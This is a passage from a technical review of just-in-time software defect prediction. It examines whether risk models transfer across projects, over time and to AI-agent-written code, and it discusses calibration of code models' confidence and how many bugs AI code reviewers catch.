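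In most comparisons based on reading effort, models trained on one project haven't worked on another. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, tested 26 methods on 67 releases and included a baseline that gives every class the same score. Herbold broke ties by taking the smaller class first, so this baseline ranks classes from shortest to longest. The first 20% of the code in that order contained 32% to 34% of the defects, and no method did significantly better.

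Nine methods, all using the same kind of classifier, tied with the baseline for first place. Herbold found in their raw output that they had put all or nearly all the classes into one category. They scored well because the tie-break set the order of classes within the same category.

Herbold also calculated costs on the assumption that missing a defect costs 15 times as much as a false alarm. Treating all code as defective then cost less on average than following any of the borrowed models. This result is less relevant to a queue of changes, where defects can be rarer. Under Herbold's assumption, reviewing something is worthwhile when its risk of being defective is above one in sixteen, or about 6%. About a third of the classes in the larger of Herbold's two collections were defective, so reviewing everything was bound to look good. In a project like Mozilla, where 5% of changes are defective,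 the average change falls below that threshold, so skipping it would cost less than reviewing it.

The methods that ranked best on the usual scores did not have the lowest costs, and the correlation between the score and cost rankings was close to zero (−0.05). Only six of the 26 methods were originally published with any evaluation of cost or effort.

Zhou and colleagues also found, according to Guo and colleagues, that reading the smallest modules first worked about as well as most earlier cross-project models, or better. Rahman and colleagues reported in 2012 that models trained on other projects found about as many defects as models trained on the same project, for the same amount of code inspected. Both findings can be true, because models trained on the same project often don't beat sorting by size either.

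The best reason to borrow a model from another project is that it can reduce early false alarms. Guo and colleagues' EA-Z did so while finding about as many defects as shortest first, and about half of their experiments used a borrowed model. A new team that wants its reviewers to keep using the list might reasonably borrow a model for this reason alone.

### The same project a year later

A project's own model can also go out of date, because a project changes over time in the same ways that projects differ from each other. Files grow longer, which shifts the features. A better test suite stops more bugs before the merge, which lowers the base rate. If the only person who understood the payment code leaves, small changes to it become riskier. When a team moves from writing code by hand to using AI agents, the features, the base rate and the risk of a given kind of change may all shift within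 months.

McIntosh and Kamei found in 2018 that the characteristics of bug-introducing changes shift over time, and that prediction models get worse as they age. Testing a model only on the months right after its training period will therefore overstate how well it will perform a year later.

Online methods deal with this by updating the model whenever a recent change gets its label. Cabral and Minku (2023) worked on keeping such models reliable when labels arrive late and the base rate drifts. Tabassum and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to several projects, so that a new project can start with a stream of examples from other projects and add its own as they come in.

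Retraining can't keep up with a sudden shift, though. With a 90-day waiting time, the first clean examples from after the shift arrive three months late. Defective examples can arrive sooner, but only those with bugs that people find quickly, so the new data is biased at first. Training only on recent data also leaves very few defective examples to learn from. The project with 20 changes a week produces about 26 in three months. A longer period provides more, but it also includes more examples of how the project used to work.

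### When to trust a borrowed model

A team can trust a model trained on other projects to order its review queue once the model has done better than sorting by size on a few hundred of the team's own changes. Before then, a model trained on many projects is a reasonable risk, but a model trained on a single project is a poor one, even if it works well on that project.

With 50 defective changes among 500, a measured AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.08 in either direction. A test of this size can reveal a model that does as badly as Bugzilla's did on Maven, but it can't show which of two models is better when they score 0.70 and 0.74. In that case, the team may as well use the simpler one.

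If a team wants to use the scores as probabilities, for example to let every change scored below 2% skip review, it also has to recalibrate them to its own base rate and then check how many of the changes below the cut-off turn out to be defective. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 500 such changes will contain only about ten defective ones, and a new project may need years to collect a sample that large. The team also has to repeat the check as the project evolves, so people must keep reviewing some of the changes that the model scores as safe.

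## Whether models built on human code work on AI-written code

A team that hands its coding to AI agents keeps the same files, tests and reviewers, but its risk model was trained on code that people wrote. Changing who writes the code can cause the same problems as using the model on a different project: feature values shift, the base rate of defects shifts, and some features no longer mean what they used to.

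Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train a defect predictor on human changes and try it on AI-written ones. *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of C and C++ functions that language models wrote for real software, lists as an open question whether vulnerability detectors trained on human code work on AI-written functions. The available evidence is indirect and comes from looking at what each feature measures and from studies of the bugs in AI-written code.

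### Features that describe the author

Author experience is the feature most likely to fail on AI-written code, because its value depends on which account submits the change. Devin commits under its own name. Codex commits appear under the login of the developer who used it, and fewer than 2% show any sign of the agent, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026).

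Suppose an agent had written Deniz's 127-line fix, which had a risk of about 15% in the made-up regression. If the agent uses its own new account, it has no earlier changes to those files, and the formula gives 25%. Once the account has made 1,023 changes to them, the formula gives 4%, even if the agent remembers none of that work. If the agent uses Deniz's login, the risk stays at 15%. The code is the same in all three cases. A team could instead record the experience of the person who gave the agent the task, but it would have to test whether that person's experience predicts defects.

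The number of developers who have edited a file has a similar problem. It used to be informative. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the number of minor contributors to a Windows component was more closely related to its failures than its size or complexity was. If ten people give tasks to one agent account, the count is one. But an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last may be more like a series of newcomers than a single experienced developer.

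Words in a change's description also mean something different when the code is AI-written. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. The share of fixes also depends on how people use an agent. Among Devin's changes with a standard type label, fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. A model that treats "fix" as a warning sign would therefore score Devin's pull requests and direct commits differently. The shift is bigger for models that take the whole description as input, because agents' descriptions are much longer than the ones these models were trained on.

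### Features that describe the change and its files

Size should carry over better to AI-written code, because every added line is a chance to make a mistake, whoever writes it. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents with SonarQube, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns. Copilot's fixes contained more than twice as many new problems as Devin's, although the two agents made about the same number of fixes. Most of the differences between agents disappeared when problems were counted per changed line, so the larger counts came mainly from larger changes. Cursor was a partial exception. The study counted SonarQube's warnings, most of which concern code that is hard to maintain, so it doesn't show how closely size is related to actual bugs.

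In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Claude Code's merged pull requests typically changed more lines than human ones, while Copilot's changed fewer. Sorting pull requests by lines added would therefore tend to put Claude Code's above Copilot's, which is right only if a line from each is about equally risky.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a good reason to compare a change with others in the same project. When they pooled all the repositories, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had about as many commits as the rest. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Projects probably differ in how many commits they normally put into a pull request, which hides the pattern in pooled data. (Some of those commits come after reviewers have asked for revisions, so a team can't use the final count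 to choose what to review.)

The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code is more complex than human code. The largest comparison, described below, found that AI-written functions were simpler. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which ChatGPT's solutions to programming tasks were more complex than human-written code. In whole projects, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu found that adopting coding agents was associated with more complex code, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* Complex code is presumably still easier to get wrong, but a complexity threshold learned from human code may be too high or too low for AI-written code.

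File history is probably the predictor that remains most useful for AI-written code, because it describes the code being changed. If three programmers in a row have introduced bugs into the code for shipping rules, an agent may well do so too. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) similarly assumes that defects tend to be in frequently modified files, and gives agents a project's commit history to help them find reported bugs. This is modest support, since finding an existing bug is a different task from predicting which new changes will cause one.

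The values of the history features will still drift. If agents triple the number of changes, files will have more recorded changes than those in the training data. Ranking files within each project by how often people and agents edit them would remove much of this shift.

### The mistakes in AI-written code

Even features that keep their values will work less well if agents make different mistakes than humans do. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with versions that three language models wrote from a short description of each function. They scanned all versions for suspicious patterns. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning, excluding security warnings.

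| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 55% | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% |

Human and AI-written code differed more consistently in the kinds of warnings they received than in the number. Almost half of the warnings about human Python code were for using parts of a class that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose. The most common warning about the models' Python code was for unused function inputs. In Java, people wrote overly complicated logic, while the models left in unused inputs and commands that print debugging messages.

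The set-up explains some of this result. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder received each function's list of inputs but not the rest of the program, so their code had to accept inputs whose purpose may have been unclear. An agent working in a real project can look up how other code uses the function. The models are also old (the ChatGPT version dates from April 2023). Unused inputs rarely make software behave wrongly.

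The security warnings are more worrying. In Java, the scanner flagged 6,660 human functions and between 13,620 and 43,386 from each model. In Python, it also flagged more functions from all three models than from humans, though only 3% more from Qwen2.5-Coder.

Studies of actual bugs have found that AI-written code shares some kinds of mistakes with human code but also contains different ones. According to *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), Fan and colleagues found that code from an early version of Codex shared common mistakes with human code, while Tambon and colleagues described ten patterns that differ from human bugs. Among the 333 bugs that Tambon and colleagues examined by hand, the most common kinds were misunderstanding the task and missing a corner case, which developers also considered the hardest to find and fix. *A Survey of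 Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise concludes that models have difficulty with logical reasoning and with what a program is supposed to mean.

Carla's mistake with orders of exactly 50 euros was also a missed corner case, and neither the size nor the history of her change would have revealed it. If such mistakes make up a larger share of agents' bugs, a ranking based on size and history will miss more of those bugs.

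Testers often insert small artificial faults into a program, for example by changing `>` to `>=`, to check whether their tests detect them. There is a lot of evidence that tests which catch these faults also catch real human ones, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) did not find the same link for faults made by language models. A risk score could also fail on AI-written code, even if researchers had checked it carefully on human code.

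*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that AI models' wrong solutions to programming problems failed in less varied ways than people's did. This smaller variety may make models' mistakes easier for a defect predictor to learn. If one model writes most of a company's code and keeps making the same mistake, a few labelled examples of that mistake could help a predictor find many more.

### What happens to agents' code after the merge

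Several studies have tracked agents' code after it was merged, and their results appear to conflict on whether it has more bugs than human-written code. Most of these studies use *AIDev* (2026), a large dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) built a dataset of 182 open-source projects and followed individual lines of code from May 2025 to May 2026. They recorded when and why later commits changed or deleted each line, compared lines within the same project, and adjusted for file type. Lines written by AI agents were about as likely to change as human lines. But corrections, which were mostly bug fixes, changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

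For each merged pull request, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired it. They started with fixes to the same files within 30 days, then had a language model judge whether each fix repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. They found such a fix for 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of humans' pull requests. Within the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests.

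That figure may be too high. The researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, which contains about eight human pull requests per repository, while popular repositories often receive hundreds. The search must therefore have missed many fixes made by people. Because people fix most of the bugs in human code, missing those fixes would make human code look better than it is.

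*From Observation to Explanation* (2026) examined 156 repositories and separated the agents by how people use them. Code from Codex, and from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code as a group, changed less often than human code. Devin's code changed about as often as human code when the researchers counted only structural changes. But 49.1% of the modifications to Devin's code were corrections, compared with 37.9% for human code.

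Other results favour the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones in Python projects. It divided each project's time using agents into four equal periods. In every period, SZZ traced bugs to a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the human ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and very small even then.

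For each human bug fix, Khosravani and Mockus found the previous commit to the same file. They calculated the share of these commits that a given agent had written, then divided it by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means the agent's commits precede bug fixes as often as chance predicts. The table shows their ratios for three agents alongside the other results.

| Source | What it measured | Agents compared with humans |
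|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed for any reason | 1.11 times the rate (not significant) |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by corrections | 1.49 times the rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests fixed within 30 days | 1.62 times the odds |
| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | Pull requests to which SZZ traced a bug | Equal or slightly lower |
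| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits just before a human bug fix, relative to chance | 0.33 (Claude Code), 0.38 (OpenHands), 0.56 (Aider) |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits later reverted | 0.68 (Claude Code), 1.34 (OpenHands), 0.18 (Aider) times the rate |

### Why the studies seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because code changes for many reasons. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines were less likely than human lines to change for formatting or a new release, and more likely to change because of a bug. A study that counted all changes together would find little difference between agents' lines and human lines.

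Wrong labels can also hide a real difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* uses a version of SZZ that had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in an earlier test it cites. Suppose that 10% of human pull requests and 15% of agents' pull requests really introduce a bug. With those error rates, SZZ would flag about 17.2% of the human ones and 19.9% of the agents'. Agents' pull requests would be 50% more likely to introduce a bug but would appear only 16% more likely to. Within a single period, a gap that small could easily fail to reach statistical significance or even be reversed by chance.

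Agents also get easier work. The same study found that they mostly handled repetitive, clearly defined tasks, most commonly documentation, dependency updates and tests. Correcting a help text, for example, is very unlikely to crash a program. The researchers matched human and agent pull requests by project and period but not by task, so the agents' low rate may reflect what people ask them to do.

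The ratios in Khosravani and Mockus are low partly because they count only fixes by humans. Xia and Miller found that agents made almost half of the bug fixes to lines that agents wrote. Suppose that agents write 10% of a project's commits and cause 10 of its 100 bugs. If people fix 5 of those 10 and all 90 of the others, agents caused 5 of the 95 bugs that people fixed, or 5.3%. Dividing that by agents' 10% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.53, even though an agent's commit is as likely as a person's to cause a bug. Aider's ratio of 0.56 is therefore no evidence that its code is safer. Claude Code's and OpenHands' ratios are lower than this effect alone would produce, so some of their advantage may be real, or people may assign them work in less fragile files.

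The comparison by Xia and Miller is the most convincing because it covers a year, counts fixes by both people and agents, and compares code within projects. It still doesn't fully separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of the kind of work being done. New features probably need more fixes than routine maintenance, and it's hard to tell the two apart by file type. Some changes may also have been counted as fixes only because of their wording, since agents use bug-fix keywords more often than people do and make many of the later changes to agents' code. If anything, agents' code in these projects probably had somewhat more bugs than human code.

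This difference is modest for a ranking system. If an ordinary human change has a 5% risk, multiplying the odds by 1.62 gives an agent's change a risk of about 8%. Base rates vary far more than that between projects, and a team can correct for the shift by recalibrating. It is harder to correct for an agent whose risky changes look different from a human's.

Projects also varied a lot in how agents' code compared with human code, so an average from 182 projects is a poor guide to any one of them. Xia and Miller found that where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, agents' lines changed about 6% more often relative to human lines. This counts all changes, not only bug fixes, and projects that review less may differ in other ways.

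### Different agents and new model versions

A single "AI-written" category may be too broad. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression to find which features were associated with merging in 40,214 human and agent pull requests. Each additional commit multiplied the odds of a merge by 2.11 for Copilot and by 1.57 for Codex, but lowered them by about 7% for Devin. Each additional reviewer comment raised the odds by 2.7% for human pull requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agent pull requests.

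Whether a pull request was merged is a poor measure of whether its code is correct. In 77.5% of the agents' merged pull requests, the same account submitted and merged the work, so nobody else may have approved it. Still, if the same feature can predict merging for one agent and rejection for another, a model trained on both agents' data could learn an average that fits neither.

Different agents may also produce different bugs. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested five language models on 4,442 Java tasks and found that each had its own mix of defects. In Cotroneo and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder had the most warnings of any author in Python and the fewest in Java, so a model's record in one language may be a poor guide to its record in another.

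But small samples can also create differences. Cynthia and colleagues found 23 function calls with the wrong number of inputs, 16 of them in Claude Code's work. Their dataset had only 15 pull requests from Claude Code, so one or two of them could account for most of those errors.

These patterns can change suddenly when a company updates the model behind its agents. Replacing one programmer leaves the others working as before, but a model update may change the author of most of the company's code at once, under the same account name. The new version might handle large changes well but make mistakes in the payment system, or it might stop making the mistake that the predictor had learned to recognise.

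Retraining is too slow to keep up with changes in the agents. If a team has to wait 90 days before labeling a change clean, and it updates its agents every three months, it would always be training its predictor on code from agents it no longer uses. The team can reduce the problem by recording the model version with every change and by relying more on features that describe the files.

This also limits what a team today can learn from the studies of agents' code. The agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied date from December 2024 to July 2025, and even Xia and Miller's data end in May 2026. Newer models may write code with fewer bugs, but people may also trust them with harder work.

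### The missing experiment

A direct test would use projects where people and agents both wrote code during the same months. Researchers would train a predictor on human changes made before a certain date, then test it separately on human and AI-written changes made after that date, using the same projects and period for both. If the two sets of changes were similar in size and purpose, the difference in accuracy would show how much it matters whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

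The researchers should include several kinds of predictor, because some may transfer to AI-written code better than others. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) used three suitable ones, LApredict, DeepJIT, and CodeBERT4JIT, the last of which feeds the code and description to a language model. A random forest trained on the classic features would be a useful fourth, since the researchers could remove the author's experience, the description and the file history one at a time to see which of them transfers poorly.

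The researchers would need to label the data more carefully than most existing studies do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues matched agent pull requests with later fixes to the same files, but they could confirm a fix for only about a fifth of those pull requests. A coding agent could trace each bug to its cause, and people who don't know who wrote the code could check the test examples. The researchers would also have to count fixes by both people and agents.

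They would also need a second predictor, trained on the same number of AI-written changes. If it did much better on AI-written code than the first one, the features would be related to bugs differently in AI-written code, and old human data would be a poor guide. If both did badly, AI-written bugs would be harder to predict from these features. A result from Rahman and Shihab (2026), cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, hints that this is possible. Their model predicted from the code itself which parts of the *AIDev* data people or agents would later modify, and reached an AUC of only 0.671. But it predicted modifications of any kind, which may be harder or easier to predict than bugs.

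The test is feasible. Researchers could detect a difference in AUC of 0.05 with about 500 defective changes by humans and 500 by AI. If 3.7% of AI-written changes are defective, researchers would need about 13,500 of them to get 500 defective ones. Xia and Miller's projects contain around 31,000 commits by agents.

Finally, the researchers could train a predictor on changes from one version of an agent and test it on changes from the next. A predictor trained on human code might work well on code from this year's version and still fail on code from its successor.

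## Risk signals that come from the AI that wrote the code

A language model calculates probabilities as it writes, and these could feed into a risk score without any record of past bugs. The idea that such probabilities can point to bugs is older than AI coding agents. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested it on code that people had written. They trained a simple language model to predict each token (a name, number or symbol) from the tokens near it, then measured how unpredictable each line was:

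entropy = −(1/N) Σ log₂ pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens in the line and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave token i. A token with a probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 counts as 6 bits.

In ten Java projects, buggy lines were less predictable than other lines. When a fix removed only one or two lines, those lines had about 1.7 more bits of entropy per token than the rest, so their typical token was about a third as likely. Fixing a bug usually made the code more predictable. In Netty, a networking library, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the same file had used `trySuccess` three times before. The fix cut the line's entropy from 6.0 bits to 1.3.

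Sorting lines by raw entropy was only slightly better than a random order for someone who reads 5% of the code. Some lines, such as those that declare a new class, are unpredictable but rarely wrong. The sorting became more than twice as good when Ray and colleagues compared each line with others of the same kind and gave more weight to the kinds that had often been buggy.

The method also missed a copy-and-paste mistake, where a programmer forgot to change `maxChunkSize` to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line looked normal because it already existed elsewhere, and correcting it raised the entropy by almost 6 bits. Bugs in AI-written code may often look normal too, since a language model generates code by choosing likely tokens. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that models were much more likely to reproduce a bug if it was in their training data, and that having the fix there helped only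 a little.

### Turning token probabilities into a score

Suppose an agent writes Carla's faulty line, `if total > 50:`, and gives its five tokens these probabilities:

| `if` | `total` | `>` | `50` | `:` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The average probability is 0.89, which is high despite the doubtful `>`. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.50, but this product shrinks as code gets longer, whether or not the code is right. The minimum, 0.55, is the probability of the mistaken `>`. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes a compromise of averaging the probabilities of only the few least likely tokens.

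A low probability can also mean that there were several good ways to continue. A new variable could be called `total`, `amount` or `order_total`, so each name gets a low probability although all three would work. If the model has misread the shipping rule, it may give the incorrect `>` a probability of 0.99. Some companies don't let users of their models see token probabilities.

### What calibration means

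A team that wants to use a model's confidence to decide which code to review needs to know how often the model is right at each confidence level. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches that rate, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose an agent submits 100 changes with 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct. The team expected 10 faulty changes and got 30. The agent submits another 100 changes with 60% confidence, and 60 are correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts answers with similar confidence into groups and averages the gaps:

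ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

= 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for choosing what to read. Of these 200 changes, 130 are correct, so an agent that gave every change 65% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but reviewers couldn't use its scores to decide which changes to read first because they would all be the same.

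The Brier score exposes this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for correct code and 0 for faulty code. The agent in the example scores 0.245, and always answering 65% would score 0.2275. The skill score measures the improvement over that constant answer:

skill = (0.2275 − 0.245) / 0.2275 = −0.08.

Replacing the 90% with 70% would make the agent perfectly calibrated, but its skill would rise only to 0.01, because the two groups are correct almost equally often.

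*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured this for three early models, including GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 completed a line of code with an average token probability above 90%, the result passed its tests only 52% of the time. The models were no better calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a number, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.17 and 0.60.

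Spiess and colleagues then corrected the scores with Platt scaling, a logistic regression that converts confidence into the observed chance of being correct. The average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but partly because the correction often moved every score close to the average success rate, as in the 65% example. The corrections were also specific to a task. When the researchers applied one fitted on line completion to writing whole functions, the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A team would therefore have to recalibrate for its own kind of work, and probably again after each model update.

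### Disagreement and stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model solve the same task several times. If its solutions behave differently, either some of them are wrong or the task is ambiguous.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, compared this with other signals on 1,711 programming problems and five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem, they collected one main solution and ten more. A language model judged which solutions would give the same outputs for every valid input and sorted them into groups. The score is

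confidence = 1 − (−Σ P(C) log P(C)) / log(number of solutions),

where P(C) is the share of solutions in group C. If five solutions to the shipping task include three with `>=` and two with `>`, the confidence is 0.58. If all five agree, it is 1.

This score is the same whichever solution the agent submits, so it describes the task more than the code. A simpler measure is the share of the other solutions that match the submitted one. It is 2/4 if the agent submits `>=` and 1/4 if it submits `>`. The two measures performed about equally well on the Python and Java problems, but the entropy score was better on SQL.

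The table gives each signal's AUC for ranking correct solutions above faulty ones. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the five models overall.

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.762 | 0.618 | 0.602 |
| Disagreement among 11 solutions | 0.829 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| Stated confidence, from "no chance" to "almost certain" | 0.716 | 0.548 | 0.596 |
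| Probability of "True" when asked if the solution is correct | 0.815 | 0.616 | 0.695 |

Measures based on disagreement ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Stated confidence was a weak signal, and its calibration shows why. Gemini's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.06 in Python, where the model solved 91% of the problems, and 0.46 in SQL, where it solved 45%. We would expect this from a model that states more than 90% confidence in nearly every answer, because its confidence is close to its accuracy only when the tasks are easy.

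Five extra solutions gave most of the benefit of ten. Generating five is practical for a single function, but an agent that works for hours on a change would need several times as many hours. Comparing whole changes is also harder than comparing functions. A team could limit the extra attempts to changes in critical code, where a missed bug would do the most harm.

Disagreement between solutions can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a misleading task description causes all the solutions to wrongly use `>`, the confidence is still 1. These experiments also count code as correct when it passes tests. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that most work on confidence has not looked at security, and insecure code can pass every functional test.

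### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A model's confidence could also show a reviewer which lines of a change to read closely. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. Each programmer corrected three faulty pieces of Python written by Codex, an early code model. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit, as predicted from watching nine other programmers correct the same code. Both kinds of highlighting marked about the same amount of text.

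| | No highlights | Token probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Average share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers edited | – | 26% | 65% |

Only highlighting the predicted edits helped. Programmers were significantly faster with these highlights than with ones based on token probabilities, and somewhat faster than with no highlights, though the latter difference was borderline. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. In one task, the code added an extra "0" to every answer. The predicted-edit highlights marked that "0", while the token-probability highlights marked ordinary words such as `class`, `if` and `return`.

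This is a best case for predicted edits, because the predictions came from people who had already worked on the same code. Programmers edited 13% of the tokens that the predicted edits left unmarked, compared with 21% of all tokens when there were no highlights. Editing less of the unmarked code saves effort if the highlights are right, but programmers could miss a bug there. With the extra "0" removed, for example, the code passed all the tests but still got one rare case wrong.

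*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) tested which signals could predict where new code would need edits. Stronger models repaired faulty code from GPT-4o with as few edits as possible, and the signals were then used to identify the lines that needed repair. Token probability had an AUC of 0.61, disagreement among solutions 0.72, and GPT-4o's stated confidence in each line 0.75. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on another model's internal representation of the code, reached 0.76 to 0.78, but only 0.63 to 0.66 on tasks from real GitHub projects that were not in its training data. A team would probably have to train a probe on its own repaired code.

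### How many bugs AI reviewers find

A second model can also read the finished change and look for bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues tested this on 1,000 changes, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the rest later. The AI reviewers could explore the whole project and were not told that the changes contained bugs.

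The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of the changes. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found the known bug in 47.7%.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower numbers. The best systems they tested found about a third of the known bugs in 174 changes to Python projects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Most of the gap between this study and the one by Yang and colleagues probably comes from the models tested. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, which found 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4% of the bugs that people had found after the merge in the study by Yang and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of that second set.

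AI reviewers do worse in some of the places where a team most needs help. Their detection rate fell as changes got larger, and by up to 25.5% in two very large company repositories. Only 23% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other code or of how the program behaves when it runs.

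Neither study shows how often an AI reviewer raises false alarms, because every change in both studies contains a bug. At Mozilla's base rate of 5%, if a reviewer detected 72% of the defective changes and also flagged 20% of the clean ones, only 16% of its warnings would be correct. If it flagged half of the clean changes, only 7% of its warnings would be correct.

Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, so a team that flagged every change with a finding would probably flag nearly all changes. The team would need a severity cut-off, which would miss some bugs. The known bug was the top-ranked finding in only 42% of the changes.

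Other evidence on false alarms is indirect. Pereira and colleagues used language models to judge review comments, and the models rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, although it missed most of the known bugs. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers in 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. More than half of the rejected AI suggestions were wrong or addressed a problem that the developer solved another way. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can lead models to criticise correct code more often.

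### When two checks miss the same bugs

A second check is useful only if it catches bugs that the first one missed. Suppose an agent's review of its own work catches 70 of 100 bugs, and another model that also catches 70% of bugs then reviews the code. If their misses are unrelated, the second model catches 21 of the remaining 30 bugs and 9 get through. If they tend to miss the same bugs, more get through:

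share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Extra bugs caught by the second check | Bugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 |

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. A reviewer that catches 50% of bugs lets 15 through if its misses are unrelated to the first check's, while one that catches 70% lets 19.5 through if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first check's.

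We can estimate this correlation between people and an AI reviewer from Yang and colleagues' results. Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they had missed. Together, people and the AI caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with the 86% we would expect if their misses were unrelated, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. The true correlation is probably higher, because the study couldn't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

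Two language models are likely to have more in common, since they learn from similar data. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike. This is a reason to doubt that switching to another company's model makes the second check independent, though it doesn't give a value for ρ, because code review is not multiple choice.

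Repeating a review with the same model still produces new findings, because they vary from run to run. In the same study, two reviews by one model had 52.2% of their combined findings in common. If both reviews have the same number of findings, about 31% of the second review's are new, though some may be false alarms. Extra reviewers can be an expensive way to find more bugs. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, using several agents improved detection by up to 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore further improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%.

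The AI that wrote the code can also pass its mistake on to the reviewer. Yang and colleagues observed AI reviewers accepting misleading descriptions and code comments, and agents writing long descriptions. An agent that has misread the shipping rule may describe its change as "free shipping above 50 euros" and write tests for orders of 49 and 51 euros. The code, the description and the tests all agree, so only someone who checks the original rule will notice that an order of exactly 50 euros should also ship free. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites evidence that tests written by language models tend to reflect the same errors as the code those models write.

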